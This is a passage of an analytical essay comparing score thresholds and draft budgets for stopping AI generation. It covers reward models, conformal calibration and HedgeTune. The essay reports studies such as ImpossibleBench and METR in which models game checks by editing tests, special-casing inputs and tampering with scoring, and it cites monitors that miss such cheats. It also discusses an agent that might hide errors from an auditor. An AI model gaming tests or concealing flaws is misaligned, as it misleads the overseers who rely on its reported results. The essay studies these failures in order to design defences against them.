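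Each model could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. This is a threshold rule with a cap, on a task where the honest pass rate is zero. In the earlier calculation for such tasks, every result delivered under a fixed threshold was an exploit, but the system found exploits only by chance, whereas here it can search for them deliberately.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects, and on 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On the one-off version of LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles, it cheated on only 2.9 percent. The near-miss effect doesn't readily explain why GPT-5 cheated more on the one-off SWE-bench tasks than on the conflicting ones. An honest program fails just one altered test in the one-off version, but it can come equally close to passing in the conflicting version.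 GPT-5 may have cheated less on the conflicting tasks because a test suite that openly contradicts itself is easier to recognize as broken, or harder to pass by cheating.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four kinds: editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, interfering with how the computer compares results, and storing extra information so that the same question gets different answers. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each kind in more than 14 percent of their successful cheats, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in at least 79 percent of theirs. Making the tests read-only therefore worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, but it left the other kinds of cheating available. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but worsened results on ordinary tasks.

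On the puzzles, the prompt's wording greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of tasks with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest one. o3's rate fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. Both models still cheated on more than 85 percent of tasks when the prompt left out the request to "pass all tests" and asked them only to follow the description and leave the tests alone. The strict wording had much less effect on the larger software tasks, where it reduced GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent.

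Averaged over the models, allowing several attempts raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, which are impossible to pass honestly, from 33 to 38 percent. It also raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80 to 83 percent. If a false pass did as much harm as an honest pass did good, the extra attempts would do more good than harm if fewer than three-eighths of the tasks were impossible. If a false pass did ten times as much harm, that limit would fall to about 6 percent.

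The most useful result came when Zhong and colleagues let the models end a run by asking for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12. The strict instructions had already told the models to stop and explain faulty tests, but without this option the runs continued for a fixed number of turns, with a failure message after each submission. Some of the original cheating may therefore have come from models that could not end the run by refusing honestly. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1, so other protections are needed too.

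A second model that watches for cheating can't reliably catch it either. In the same study, these monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger tasks, where there is more code to hide a cheat in.

These rates come from tasks designed to be impossible, and every run had a bar to meet. They show how a system may behave when honest work can't meet the bar, but not whether the same system would have cheated less if told to pass as many tests as possible within ten attempts.

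### Capped scores and open-ended ones

METR has published the closest thing to a comparison between the two rules in AI systems. In its tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, where scores have a maximum of 1 and many tasks are pass or fail. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks where better work keeps earning a better score, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

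The direction of the difference fits the incentives, because a model has nothing to gain after success under a capped score but can always gain by raising an open-ended one. RE-Bench cheats often produced results far beyond anything honest work could reach. But METR names other differences between the task sets. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea of cheating. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different.

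METR also looked for cheating in different ways on RE-Bench and HCAST. On RE-Bench, its staff picked out suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where those scores had led them to cheating. They found many failed attempts to cheat that they would have missed by looking only at scores. On HCAST, every success scores 1, so high scores can't be used to spot cheating. Instead, another language model read the transcripts and flagged suspicious ones for people to check.

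The HCAST figure may therefore be too low, but missed cheats alone are unlikely to explain a 43-fold gap, because the monitoring model would have had to miss 42 of every 43. When METR compared the detection methods on runs by an older Claude model, the monitor caught four of the five cheats found by either method, and the high-score check caught three. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, and METR warns that it may have undercounted substantially. Visible scoring code remains a more serious rival explanation. Separating its effect from that of the rule would require running the same tasks with the same scoring code and changing only the instruction, from "reach this score" to "get the best score you can".

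Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped on the RE-Bench task that METR used to test this. METR tried four added instructions, with 20 runs each. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when told to solve the task as intended or not to cheat, and in 14 of 20 when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists and having real consequences. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Stating more clearly what the user wants is therefore of limited use against a system that can already tell when its plan goes against the user's intention.

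People who did METR's tasks earned money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few used them. This agrees with the word-game result that an open-ended reward doesn't by itself make people cheat much. The evidence on o3 suggests the opposite, though the confounds leave room for doubt. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can raise its score without limit in a single step by tampering with the scoring program, whereas a person who adds false words has to tell one small lie at a time.

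*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on four kinds of task: processing data, searching logs, reconstructing records and speeding up programs. It applied the same detection rules to every task. All seven models with an overall cheating rate above 1 percent cheated most often when speeding up programs, the task closest to an open-ended score. The differences were modest. For o3, the rate was 14.5 percent, compared with 7.5 to 13.2 percent on the other three. Every task graded correctness as pass or fail, so the small gap is weak evidence about truly open-ended scores.

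Differences between models were larger. The overall cheating rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8 percent for o3 and 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, but its later training put much less emphasis on reinforcement learning. Its rate was 0.6 percent. Changing the model may therefore affect the amount of cheating far more than changing the stopping rule. The newest models in this test date from late 2025, so these rates can't be used to predict how often a particular later model will cheat.

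Harder tasks led to more cheating in all 13 models. Thaman made harder versions by adding data, tightening limits and including misleading inputs, while leaving the same shortcuts available. A successful honest solution then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The cheating rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This pattern would be expected if a system weighs the effort of honest work against that of a shortcut. It also means that the temptation to cheat on a fixed bar is strongest on hard tasks, where exploits found by chance are also most dangerous.

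The smallest figures may be unreliable. Thaman reports ten instances of six steps for each model and kind of work, plus some longer chains. With so few cases, a single cheat would put the rate above 1 percent, yet several rates for individual kinds of work are below that.

The most common kinds of cheating were faking or skipping required steps (31 percent of cases) and using leaked information (24 percent). When Thaman restricted access to files and checked the work more strictly, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the success rate hardly changed. No available evidence shows that the choice between a bar and a budget reduces cheating by as much.

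### "Good enough" as an agent's own goal

In the setups described so far, a program outside the agent checks whether the work is good enough. Theorists have mostly worried about agents that have "good enough" as their own goal and decide for themselves when they have reached it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI whose designers ask it for exactly one million paperclips, hoping that a limited goal will limit what it does. The AI can never be completely certain it has made them, because it might have miscounted or have a false memory. If it values only success, checking again always has some expected value, and so does building more machinery for checking. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, asks how anyone could request ten paperclips without asking the AI to devote the universe to slightly better odds of success.

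The gains from further checks become tiny. If the chance of a mistake is one in 1,000 and each check halves it, the tenth check raises the probability of success by about one in a million. An agent with no other use for its resources would still make that check. An agent that valued each check's cost at one millionth of the value of success would stop after nine. The second agent applies Weitzman's comparison of cost and expected gain to certainty instead of quality. Giving an agent a cost of effort therefore answers Bostrom in principle, but the designers have to make sure that cost includes the harm its checking does to everyone else.

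Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a LessWrong post that predates his definition of a limited satisficer, raises a separate problem. His satisficer aims for a certain level of expected utility. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, a 90 percent chance of ten paperclips is enough. Armstrong compares a world containing an agent that maximizes the utility $U$ with one containing an agent that only satisfices:

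$$E[U \mid \text{maximizer}] \geq E[U \mid \text{satisficer}]$$

The inequality holds because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. A satisficer that can rewrite itself can therefore reach its target easily by becoming a maximizer, instead of working out a complicated plan first. Armstrong concluded that people should assume a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer, unless its designers find a very careful way to forbid this change.

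A commenter gave an example in which an agent can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9 because they meet her target, so before the toss she expects only 8.5 on average. A maximizer would refuse the 9 to get 10, and so would expect 9 on average. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the coin lands. Another reply was that an agent that can commit to a whole plan doesn't need to rewrite itself. It can decide in advance to refuse the 9, but then it already acts like a maximizer.

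Several readers objected to Armstrong's definition. Under it, a one in $10^{100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips counts as good enough, because the average is 10. If the agent counts no more than 9 paperclips in any outcome before taking the average, that gamble is almost worthless. Armstrong agreed that such an agent is possible but replied that it is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. By the end, he and his main critic agreed on how each agent would behave and disagreed mostly about which one should be called a satisficer.

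Several comments point out that a target alone gives an agent no reason to prefer one way of reaching it over another. The agent might remain a satisficer, become a maximizer, or build a maximizing helper that keeps running after the agent has finished. In practice, some agents do start other agents, so a program that stops the main agent at a score of 8 must also stop anything that agent started.

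A threshold rule for drafts avoids Bostrom's problem because it depends only on the score the judge recorded. Evidence that a million paperclips exist is never complete, but a program can settle whether a logged 8.2 meets the threshold by comparing two numbers. Rereading the log entry wouldn't make the result any more certain. If the score meets the threshold, the outside program ends the run, even if the agent still has doubts.

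This certainty applies only to the score, not to the summary's quality. A record is also much easier to fake than a million paperclips. In ImpossibleBench, for example, models edited the tests. The reply therefore works only if the agent cannot alter the log, the judge or the program that compares the score with the bar.

If the operator may later audit the summary and withdraw the pass, a system that cares about keeping the pass also has a reason to keep the audit from finding errors. A comment under Armstrong's post describes an extreme case in which an agent must never let its expected utility fall below the target. Once it reached the target, the agent would blind itself or switch itself off so that no new information could lower its estimate. A writing system with a similar goal would have reason to stop looking for errors in its summary as soon as it scored 8, and to make any that remain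 hard for an auditor to find.

### Choosing a safer way to pass

If a target leaves open how the agent should reach it, the designers can fill that gap deliberately. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, takes this approach. In its designs, users specify ranges, which the project calls *aspirations*, for the things they care about, rather than an objective function for the agent to maximize. For example, a climate-managing system might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

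The agent can choose among acceptable plans by separate safety criteria, such as how much a plan would change its surroundings, because usually many more plans satisfy such a request than maximize a function. This addresses the undefined behavior of Armstrong's satisficer. It also resembles the suggestion in the comments on *Defining a limited satisficer* that a well-behaved agent should try the curtains before the satellite, but here the preference for mild methods doesn't depend on the order of the search.

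SatisfIA's approach, which gives an agent a range to aim for, is less distinct from satisficing than SatisfIA suggests. SatisfIA argues that a satisficer still has a "more is better" objective and only stops partway, so it remains open to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But a range also relies on measurements. An agent aiming for 8 to 9 with a summary at 7.9 has the same reason to invent a figure as an agent with a bar of 8, unless a safety criterion penalizes the invention. The upper limit does help with exploits that score far too high, because a sudden 9.9 would fall outside the range.

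In the grant example, the corresponding design would collect several summaries that score at least 8 and choose among them by a different measure. It might deliver the summary with the fewest figures that a program can't find in the application. An agent that knows this gains nothing by raising the score of a draft that already passes, and inventing a figure makes a draft less likely to be chosen. The agent could still try to deceive the program, so the program needs the same protection as the judge.

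The project has about 15 part-time volunteers and tests its agents in small simulated worlds rather than on writing tasks. Its method also takes more attempts than stopping at the first result that passes the bar. If one draft summary in four passes, for example, getting one that passes takes four drafts on average, while getting three to choose from takes twelve.

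## How to set the bar and how to set the budget

Even if a system can't tamper with its judge, somebody still has to choose the score or the number of drafts at which it stops. "Best of 20 drafts" only requires the judge to rank the drafts for a single task correctly, but "stop at 8" works only if an 8 means the same thing on every task. If the judge gives an 8 to a good summary of one grant application and to a poor summary of another, the system stops both times, and the second committee gets the poor summary.

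### Why a reward model has no natural bar

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the model's scores until they predict these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of response $a$ to prompt $x$, the formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. Adding any number $c(x)$ to both scores leaves that probability unchanged:

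$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}$$

$$\frac{e^{r(x,a)+c(x)}}{e^{r(x,a)+c(x)}+e^{r(x,b)+c(x)}} = \frac{e^{c(x)}\,e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{c(x)}\left(e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}\right)} = P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, so no amount of this data can determine $c(x)$ or where zero lies on each prompt. Score differences within a prompt are still meaningful, because a response that scores one point higher than another should win 73 percent of the time.

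Suppose a reward model scores the summaries of one application between 2 and 4 and those of another between −3 and −1. With a bar of 1, every summary of the first application passes and none of the second does. A reward model that swapped the two ranges would fit the annotators' choices equally well.

Kalayci and colleagues found that the median reward for the same model's answers varied widely across 100 prompts, so they rejected a fixed threshold. Khalaf and colleagues ran one of their experiments on 60,000 responses to a single prompt so that the scores would be comparable.

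The bar is easier to set for a language-model judge with a rubric, because the rubric describes what an 8 requires. The operator still has to find out which drafts actually get an 8. In Kim's experiment with tables, most scores were so close to the maximum that a bar of 90 out of 100 would have stopped most runs at once. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, had a language model score answers from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. They had to fit the cutoff on examples from the task itself because they found it hard to calibrate the judge any other way.

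### Fitting a fixed score to labelled drafts

An operator can use people's verdicts to estimate how often unacceptable work would beat a fixed score. Suppose committee members have rejected 99 summaries, and the operator sets the bar at the fifth-highest score among them. A new unacceptable summary from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5 percent chance of beating the bar. Statisticians call this *conformal calibration*. The 5 percent holds however inaccurate the judge is, but with a poor judge the bar ends up so high that few good summaries pass.

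That figure is for a single summary, though. Over 20 unacceptable summaries, the chance of a false pass grows to about 64 percent, just as it did with 20 readings of one summary. The remedy is to calibrate whole runs instead of single drafts:

1. Take 99 past applications and have the generator write 20 summaries of each.
2. For each application, have a person read the summaries from the highest score down, and record the score of the first unacceptable one.
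3. Set the bar at the fifth-highest of the 99 recorded scores, and accept only summaries that beat it.

For a new application of the same kind, the chance that any unacceptable summary among the first 20 scores above this bar is at most 5 percent. This limit holds if the system stops after 20 drafts and reports failure when none has passed, but not if it delivers its highest-scoring draft instead. The method also works for revision loops, as long as the calibration runs use the same loop.

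The 5 percent is an average over tasks. If 90 percent of applications carry no risk of a bad summary and the other 10 percent carry a 50 percent risk, the average is still 5 percent, so a system can meet the promised error rate and still be very unreliable on hard applications. The 5 percent is also a share of all tasks, including those that end without a delivered summary. If only half the runs produce a passing summary, as many as 10 percent of the delivered summaries could be bad.

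The argument holds only if new tasks and drafts resemble those used for calibration. Changing the generator or judge breaks that resemblance, and a generator that learns where the bar is and works toward it may break it too.

### A bar taken from the task's own drafts

Another way around the missing zero point is to compare each draft with other drafts for the same task. The acceptance rate that Kalayci and colleagues use does this by comparing a draft's score $v$ with the score $\kappa$ at the prompt's 99th percentile:

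$$\min\left\{\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\ 1\right\}$$

This is twice the Bradley–Terry probability that the draft beats one at the 99th percentile, capped at 1. Adding a constant to every score on the prompt changes $v$ and $\kappa$ equally, so the constant cancels. An operator who doesn't know what another draft is worth in money can set a target rate instead. With a target of 0.9, for example, a draft passes if it scores no more than 0.2 below the 99th percentile.

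A bar set at a percentile of the generator's own outputs adapts to hard tasks, where a fixed score would keep the system searching until it found an exploit. But a percentile bar doesn't guarantee quality, because the best 1 percent of summaries pass even if the generator can't summarize an application properly.

Setting a percentile bar also sets an average budget. A bar at the 95th percentile passes one draft in 20 on every task, so choosing it means generating 20 drafts on average. Like best-of-N, a percentile bar uses only the ranking of drafts within a task, but it keeps the threshold rule's advantage of stopping as soon as a good draft appears.

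The operator also has to know where the percentile lies, which takes more drafts than most runs contain. In a run of twenty drafts, there is an 82 percent chance that none is above the 99th percentile. Kalayci and colleagues therefore extrapolate from a fitted curve, but the estimate can be wrong if the few best drafts don't follow that curve.

### Letting annotators reject everything

A percentile can't show that all the drafts are bad, and neither can a reward model trained only on which of two responses is better. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) lets annotators reject all the responses instead of choosing one.

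They give rejection a score of zero. When an annotator sees $J$ responses with scores $R_1$ to $R_J$, the probability of choosing response $i$ is then

$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+e^{R_1}+\dots+e^{R_J}}$$

where the 1 is $e^0$, the term for rejection. If two responses score 1.1 and 0, annotators should choose the better one 60 percent of the time, the other one 20 percent of the time and neither 20 percent of the time. Adding a constant to both scores would now change the predicted share of rejections, so the data determine the zero point.

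Rho and Lee describe the score as a response's quality minus the annotator's standard for that prompt. They expect the standard to be higher for factual prompts than for creative ones, where small errors matter less. The model learns this difference directly, without estimating the standard separately, and a draft counts as acceptable if its score is above zero.

Zero is a lenient bar, however, because an annotator who sees only a draft with that score is as likely to reject it as to accept it. An operator who wants drafts that annotators would accept 80 percent of the time needs a bar of $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. An ordinary reward model's scores don't correspond to acceptance rates in this way. The correspondence here depends on how accurately the model has learned the annotators' choices.

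The share of rejections in the training data must match annotators' actual rejection rate. Suppose annotators reject every draft in half of all cases, and an engineer deletes half of those cases to balance the data. Every learned score then rises by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and a draft that annotators would accept only a third of the time scores zero. Rho and Lee advise using the share of rejections as a diagnostic. If it is very high, the generator needs work, and if it is very low, an ordinary reward model may be enough because nearly every draft is acceptable.

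The formula also has a known weakness with similar drafts. A draft that scores zero has an even chance of rejection on its own. Adding an identical copy lowers the chance of rejecting both to one third, although someone who dislikes a draft should dislike its copy just as much. Rho and Lee accept this as an approximation and note that tasks with closely related options would need a better model.

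### Checking drafts in small batches

Rho and Lee use zero as the line and replace one large batch of drafts with several smaller ones. After each batch, the system delivers the best draft so far if it clears a bar. Otherwise, it generates another batch, until the budget runs out. It can then deliver its best draft or refuse to answer.

The bar has two proposed settings. The *inference accelerator* is meant for speed and keeps the bar at zero throughout. The *alignment guardrail* is meant for reliability and raises the bar as drafts accumulate, because the more bad drafts the judge scores, the more likely it is to overrate one.

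To calculate these bars, they first look for hard prompts. For each of 500 prompts they generated 150 drafts, and they kept the prompts on which clearly fewer than 5 percent of drafts scored above zero. At the significance level they chose, this means at most one draft in 150. They pooled the scores of all the drafts for these prompts. If $F(t)$ is the share of the pooled scores at or below $t$, the bar for $N$ drafts is the value $\tau_N$ at which

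$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

The best of $N$ drafts on a hard prompt is then no more likely to clear the bar set for $N$ drafts than a single draft is to score above zero. The bar was 0.26 for 4 drafts, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. At most about one in 4,800 drafts from the hard prompts would clear the 0.75 bar.

The formula assumes a single check. With several checks, the total chance of a false pass is about $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$ times the intended level, with one term per check. That is 1.5 times for two batches of 16 and 2.7 times for eight batches of 4, which is still far better than leaving the bar at zero. A more serious weakness is that the judge's own ratings determine which prompts count as hard. If it regularly overrates bad drafts on some prompts, those prompts never enter the calculation.

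### What the experiment found

Rho and Lee tested the method on movie reviews. They trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone. Instead of human annotators, they used a sentiment classifier, which rated each continuation from −1 to 1. They added random noise to these ratings to simulate 10,000 choices, each between picking one of two continuations and rejecting both. A continuation counted as acceptable if the classifier rated it above zero.

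With 32 drafts in plain best-of-N, the reward model approved 210 unacceptable winners, up from 104 with one draft. The average true rating also rose over that range, so best-of-32 did not deliver worse reviews on average. The reward model may also have approved more good reviews, so the count alone doesn't show that its approval became less reliable. But at 32 drafts it approved 54 percent of the unacceptable winners, which made its approval a poor safeguard.

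The table compares best-of-32 with the two settings, each of which uses up to two batches of 16. The counts in each column add up to 2,000, but Rho and Lee give the number of test prompts as 1,000.

| | Best-of-32 | Guardrail | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and approved | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable but approved | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Unacceptable and rejected | 177 | 336 | 192 |
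| Acceptable but rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Average time | 7.98 s | not given | 6.16 s |

The guardrail reduced false approvals by 70 percent, from 210 to 63. It also rejected 548 acceptable reviews instead of 74, or about three more for each false approval it avoided. This is worthwhile if a false approval does more than three times as much harm as a needless rejection, which may well be the case when a rejected summary goes to a human writer. The improvement came from the higher bar and not the batches, because the accelerator used the same batches with a bar of zero and made slightly more false approvals than best-of-32.

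The accelerator took 22 percent less time than best-of-32 and approved the same share of acceptable reviews, 95.4 percent. It saves time by skipping the second batch when the first already contains a draft that scores above zero.

The test leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is learning a standard that changes with the prompt. The simulated annotators applied the same standard to every prompt, because rejection always had a rating of zero on the classifier's scale. The experiment therefore shows only that a reward model can learn a fixed standard from noisy choices, although the method is meant for standards that vary. Positive sentiment is also much easier to judge than whether a summary is faithful to a long application. An operator with real annotators would have to check that the learned zero matches the annotators' standard on several kinds of task.

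### A budget is easy to state

Setting a budget doesn't require a zero point, a percentile or rejected drafts. Most operators could base it on what they can afford. The best number of drafts is harder to find because it depends on the task, even with an accurate judge. In the earlier exponential example, it is the mean quality divided by the cost of a draft. This gives 20 drafts when the mean is 1 and the cost is 0.05, but 10 when a harder application lowers the mean to 0.5.

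A moderate mistake in the budget does little damage when the judge is accurate. In that example, writing 10 drafts instead of 20 lowers the net value from 2.6 to 2.4, and writing 40 lowers it to 2.3. Setting a bar too high can do more damage. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases the average run from 20 drafts to 148, which cost 7.4 and produce a summary worth 6.0. The number of drafts grows exponentially as the bar rises, whereas doubling a budget only doubles the cost.

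When the judge makes mistakes, extra drafts can lower quality as well as cost money. The operator then needs some drafts with both a judge's score and a trusted verdict. Khalaf and colleagues use such pairs in *HedgeTune*, an algorithm for finding the number of drafts at which quality peaks:

1. Collect drafts with a judge's score and a true score for each.
2. Replace each judge's score with its percentile $u$ among the generator's drafts. The true scores then trace out the quality curve $Q(u)$ used earlier.
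3. Find the $N$ at which a slightly larger budget would neither raise nor lower the expected quality, and round it to a whole number.

In the last step, the algorithm solves

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

The left side is the rate at which the quality of best-of-N changes with $N$. The factor $1 + N \ln u$ is positive for the highest percentiles and negative for the rest. With 20 drafts, it changes sign at the 95th percentile, so more drafts help as long as quality in the top 5 percent, weighted by the formula, exceeds the weighted quality below it.

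For example, suppose true quality equals the percentile up to 0.98, and everything above that is a worthless exploit. The equation then gives $N = 6.6$, which rounds to 7. The average quality is 0.74 with 7 drafts, 0.62 with 20, and 0.35 with 50, which is less than the 0.48 of a single random draft.

HedgeTune can fail if quality changes direction more than once as $N$ grows. It can also fail if the only turning point is a minimum. In what Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking", quality first falls and then recovers, so solving HedgeTune's equation gives the worst budget instead of the best. Plotting the estimated quality for each $N$ avoids this mistake, and is easy once you have the labelled drafts.

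The same labels can tune a method that keeps the budget fixed. *Soft best-of-N* usually chooses the highest-scoring draft but sometimes a lower-scoring one, and a single setting controls how strongly it favors high scores. HedgeTune searches for the setting at which the score percentile and the true quality of delivered drafts are no longer correlated. In a simulation where true quality fell as scores rose within the top 5 percent, HedgeTune achieved about 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N when there were about 50 or more drafts.

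Khalaf and colleagues also tried these methods on responses from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained much smaller reward models on choices made by a larger one, which also supplied the true scores, so these were easy to obtain. When quality rose and then fell as the budget grew, tuning found the best budget. When a reward model's scores consistently ran opposite to the true scores, picking a draft at random worked best. They suggest that an operator could also get true scores from a stronger model, since the calibration happens only once. Any errors in that model would then affect the choice of budget.

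### Checking the budget on the other half of the data

An operator who tries eight budgets on the same labelled tasks and keeps the best one will usually overestimate how well it performs, because its top score is partly luck. Gui and colleagues avoid this by choosing the budget using half the tasks and testing it on the other half.

Their audit uses the public dataset with 32 responses per prompt. On one half of the data, they repeat their comparison of the top four responses with all 32. If the top four are no worse, they keep the budget at 32. Otherwise, they pick the best cap from 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32, and measure its gain on the other half. They then swap the halves and repeat the process.

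Once all 32 responses have labels, a formula gives the expected result of drawing any smaller number of them, so there is no need to repeat best-of-N at each budget. For example, with four draws, the highest-scoring response has a 4-in-32 chance of being included, and best-of-N always selects it if it is.

The audit covered 65 pairings of a judge with a task, with two budget choices per pairing, each made on half of the data. A cap clearly helped on the other half in only nine of these 130 choices, eight on Python problems and one on science questions. Averaged over all pairings, the share of correct answers was 0.85 percentage points higher than when always using 32 drafts. Nearly all of this gain came from the six pairings with bad top scores, where it averaged 9.2 points. Soft best-of-N, tuned on the same data, also gained 9.2 points there, but the cap takes less compute and is easier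 to explain.

Gui and colleagues needed labels to predict where a cap would help. Their label-based check ranked a case where a cap helped above one where it didn't 98 percent of the time. A check that used only the spread of the highest scores did so 36 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

In a smaller audit, an operator could have people judge only the first draft, the best of the first 4 and the best of the first 16 on each task, which takes at most three verdicts per task instead of 32. The result is less precise. If two budgets lead to different verdicts on a quarter of 100 tasks, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a very bad judge, but not to choose between 12 drafts and 16.

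### When a setting stops being valid

Each of these numbers is specific to one combination of generator, judge and task. The six judges that needed a cap on drafts for Python problems did not need one for the other four kinds of task in the dataset. Applying that cap of one or two drafts to mathematics would have lost most of the benefit of choosing among drafts.

The best budget can also depend on what input the judge is given. On one set of mathematics problems, the reward model Tulu did best with 4 drafts when it was given only the answers. When it was also given the questions, it did best with 64, and results did not clearly decline with more drafts.

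An operator should therefore repeat the calibration after any change to the generator, the judge or its prompt. Setting aside a few labelled tasks for this makes the check much less work. The table lists what each method needs and how a change affects it.

| Method | Labelled data | What it guarantees | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score with conformal calibration | Whole runs on about 100 typical tasks, with people reading down to the first bad draft | A chosen limit on how often a bad draft passes, averaged over tasks | A new generator or judge, a longer run or a different mix of tasks |
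| Percentile bar | None | The same average number of drafts on every task, if the percentile is estimated well | It adapts to a new generator, but fails with a judge that gives its top scores to bad drafts |
| Learned acceptability line | Thousands of choices with an option to reject everything | No strict guarantee; zero means even odds of acceptance if the model has learned well | A generator whose drafts differ from the training examples, annotators with other standards, or any new judge until someone trains it on such choices |
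| Budget set by cost | None | A known maximum cost | Nothing breaks the cost limit, but a new generator or judge can make the number wasteful or harmful |
| HedgeTune | Drafts with both a judge's score and a true score | The best average budget for those drafts, if quality has a single peak | A new generator or judge, or a curve with several turning points |
| Split-data audit | Verdicts on all 32 drafts for each task, in two halves | Evidence from unused tasks that a cap helps, for budgets up to 32 | A new generator, judge, input format or kind of task, or a budget above 32 |

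## Rules that combine a bar with a budget

Even a carefully chosen bar will be too high for some tasks, and a carefully chosen budget will waste drafts on others. An operator can limit both mistakes by using a bar and a budget together. The simplest way is the capped threshold rule, with a bar $t$ and a cap of $N$ drafts:

1. Produce a draft and score it.
2. If the score is at least $t$, deliver the draft and stop.
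3. If this was draft number $N$, stop and do whatever the operator has chosen for runs without a pass.
4. Otherwise, return to step 1.

If the pass rate is $p$, the chance of reaching the cap without a pass is $(1-p)^N$, and the average number of drafts is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

If each draft has a 5 percent chance of passing and the cap is 20 drafts, 36 percent of runs end without a pass, and the average run takes 12.8 drafts.

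The table uses the exponential example again, in which drafts have a mean quality of 1 and cost 0.05 each. Here the capped rule delivers its best draft if none has passed. The last column shows the results if the mean is only 0.5 and the operator doesn't change the settings.

| Rule | Average drafts | Average quality | Net value | Net value on the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar of 3.0, no cap | 20 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −16.5 |
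| Bar of 3.0, cap of 20 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Best-of-20 | 20 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The cap gives up a little value when the bar is right but prevents a very large loss when the bar is wrong. On the harder task, almost no draft passes the bar, so the capped rule does nearly the same thing as best-of-20.

The capped rule also limits how much more likely any harmful draft can become. The system delivers a particular passing draft at step $k$ only if the $k-1$ drafts before it failed. Adding up its chances of delivery over all $N$ steps gives the draft's original probability multiplied by the average number of drafts, given by the formula above. That average is never more than $N$, the limit for best-of-N, or $1/p$, the limit for an uncapped bar. The multiplier for a draft below the bar is smaller still, even if the system delivers its best draft at the cap. In the example, the limit is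 12.8, compared with 20 for either rule alone.

### Exploits under a cap

In the earlier example, exploits made up 0.5 percent of drafts on every task, and a fixed bar became more dangerous as honest passes became rarer. The next table adds a cap of ten drafts.

| Honest drafts that pass | Runs with a pass | Runs that deliver an exploit as a pass | Exploits among delivered passes |
|---|---|---|---|
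| 49.5% | 99.9% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 9.5% | 65% | 3.3% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 100% |

Without a cap, the risk rose from 1 to 100 percent. With the cap, it never exceeds best-of-10's 4.9 percent, and on the easy task it is a fifth of that. This comparison assumes that exploits outscore every other draft. If they barely clear the bar, best-of-10 is again safer on every task that an honest draft can pass.

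However, a cap doesn't make a pass more trustworthy. On the impossible task, 95 percent of runs end at the cap, and the operator can correctly conclude that something is wrong. The other 5 percent return a summary marked as good enough, and every one of those summaries is an exploit. The operator can't tell this from a single run, but a low pass rate across many runs on similar tasks is a warning sign. If only 49 runs in 1,000 pass, somebody should read those 49 summaries before anyone uses them.

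### When no draft passes

When a run reaches the cap, the system can deliver its best draft marked as below the bar, deliver nothing, or refer the task to a person.

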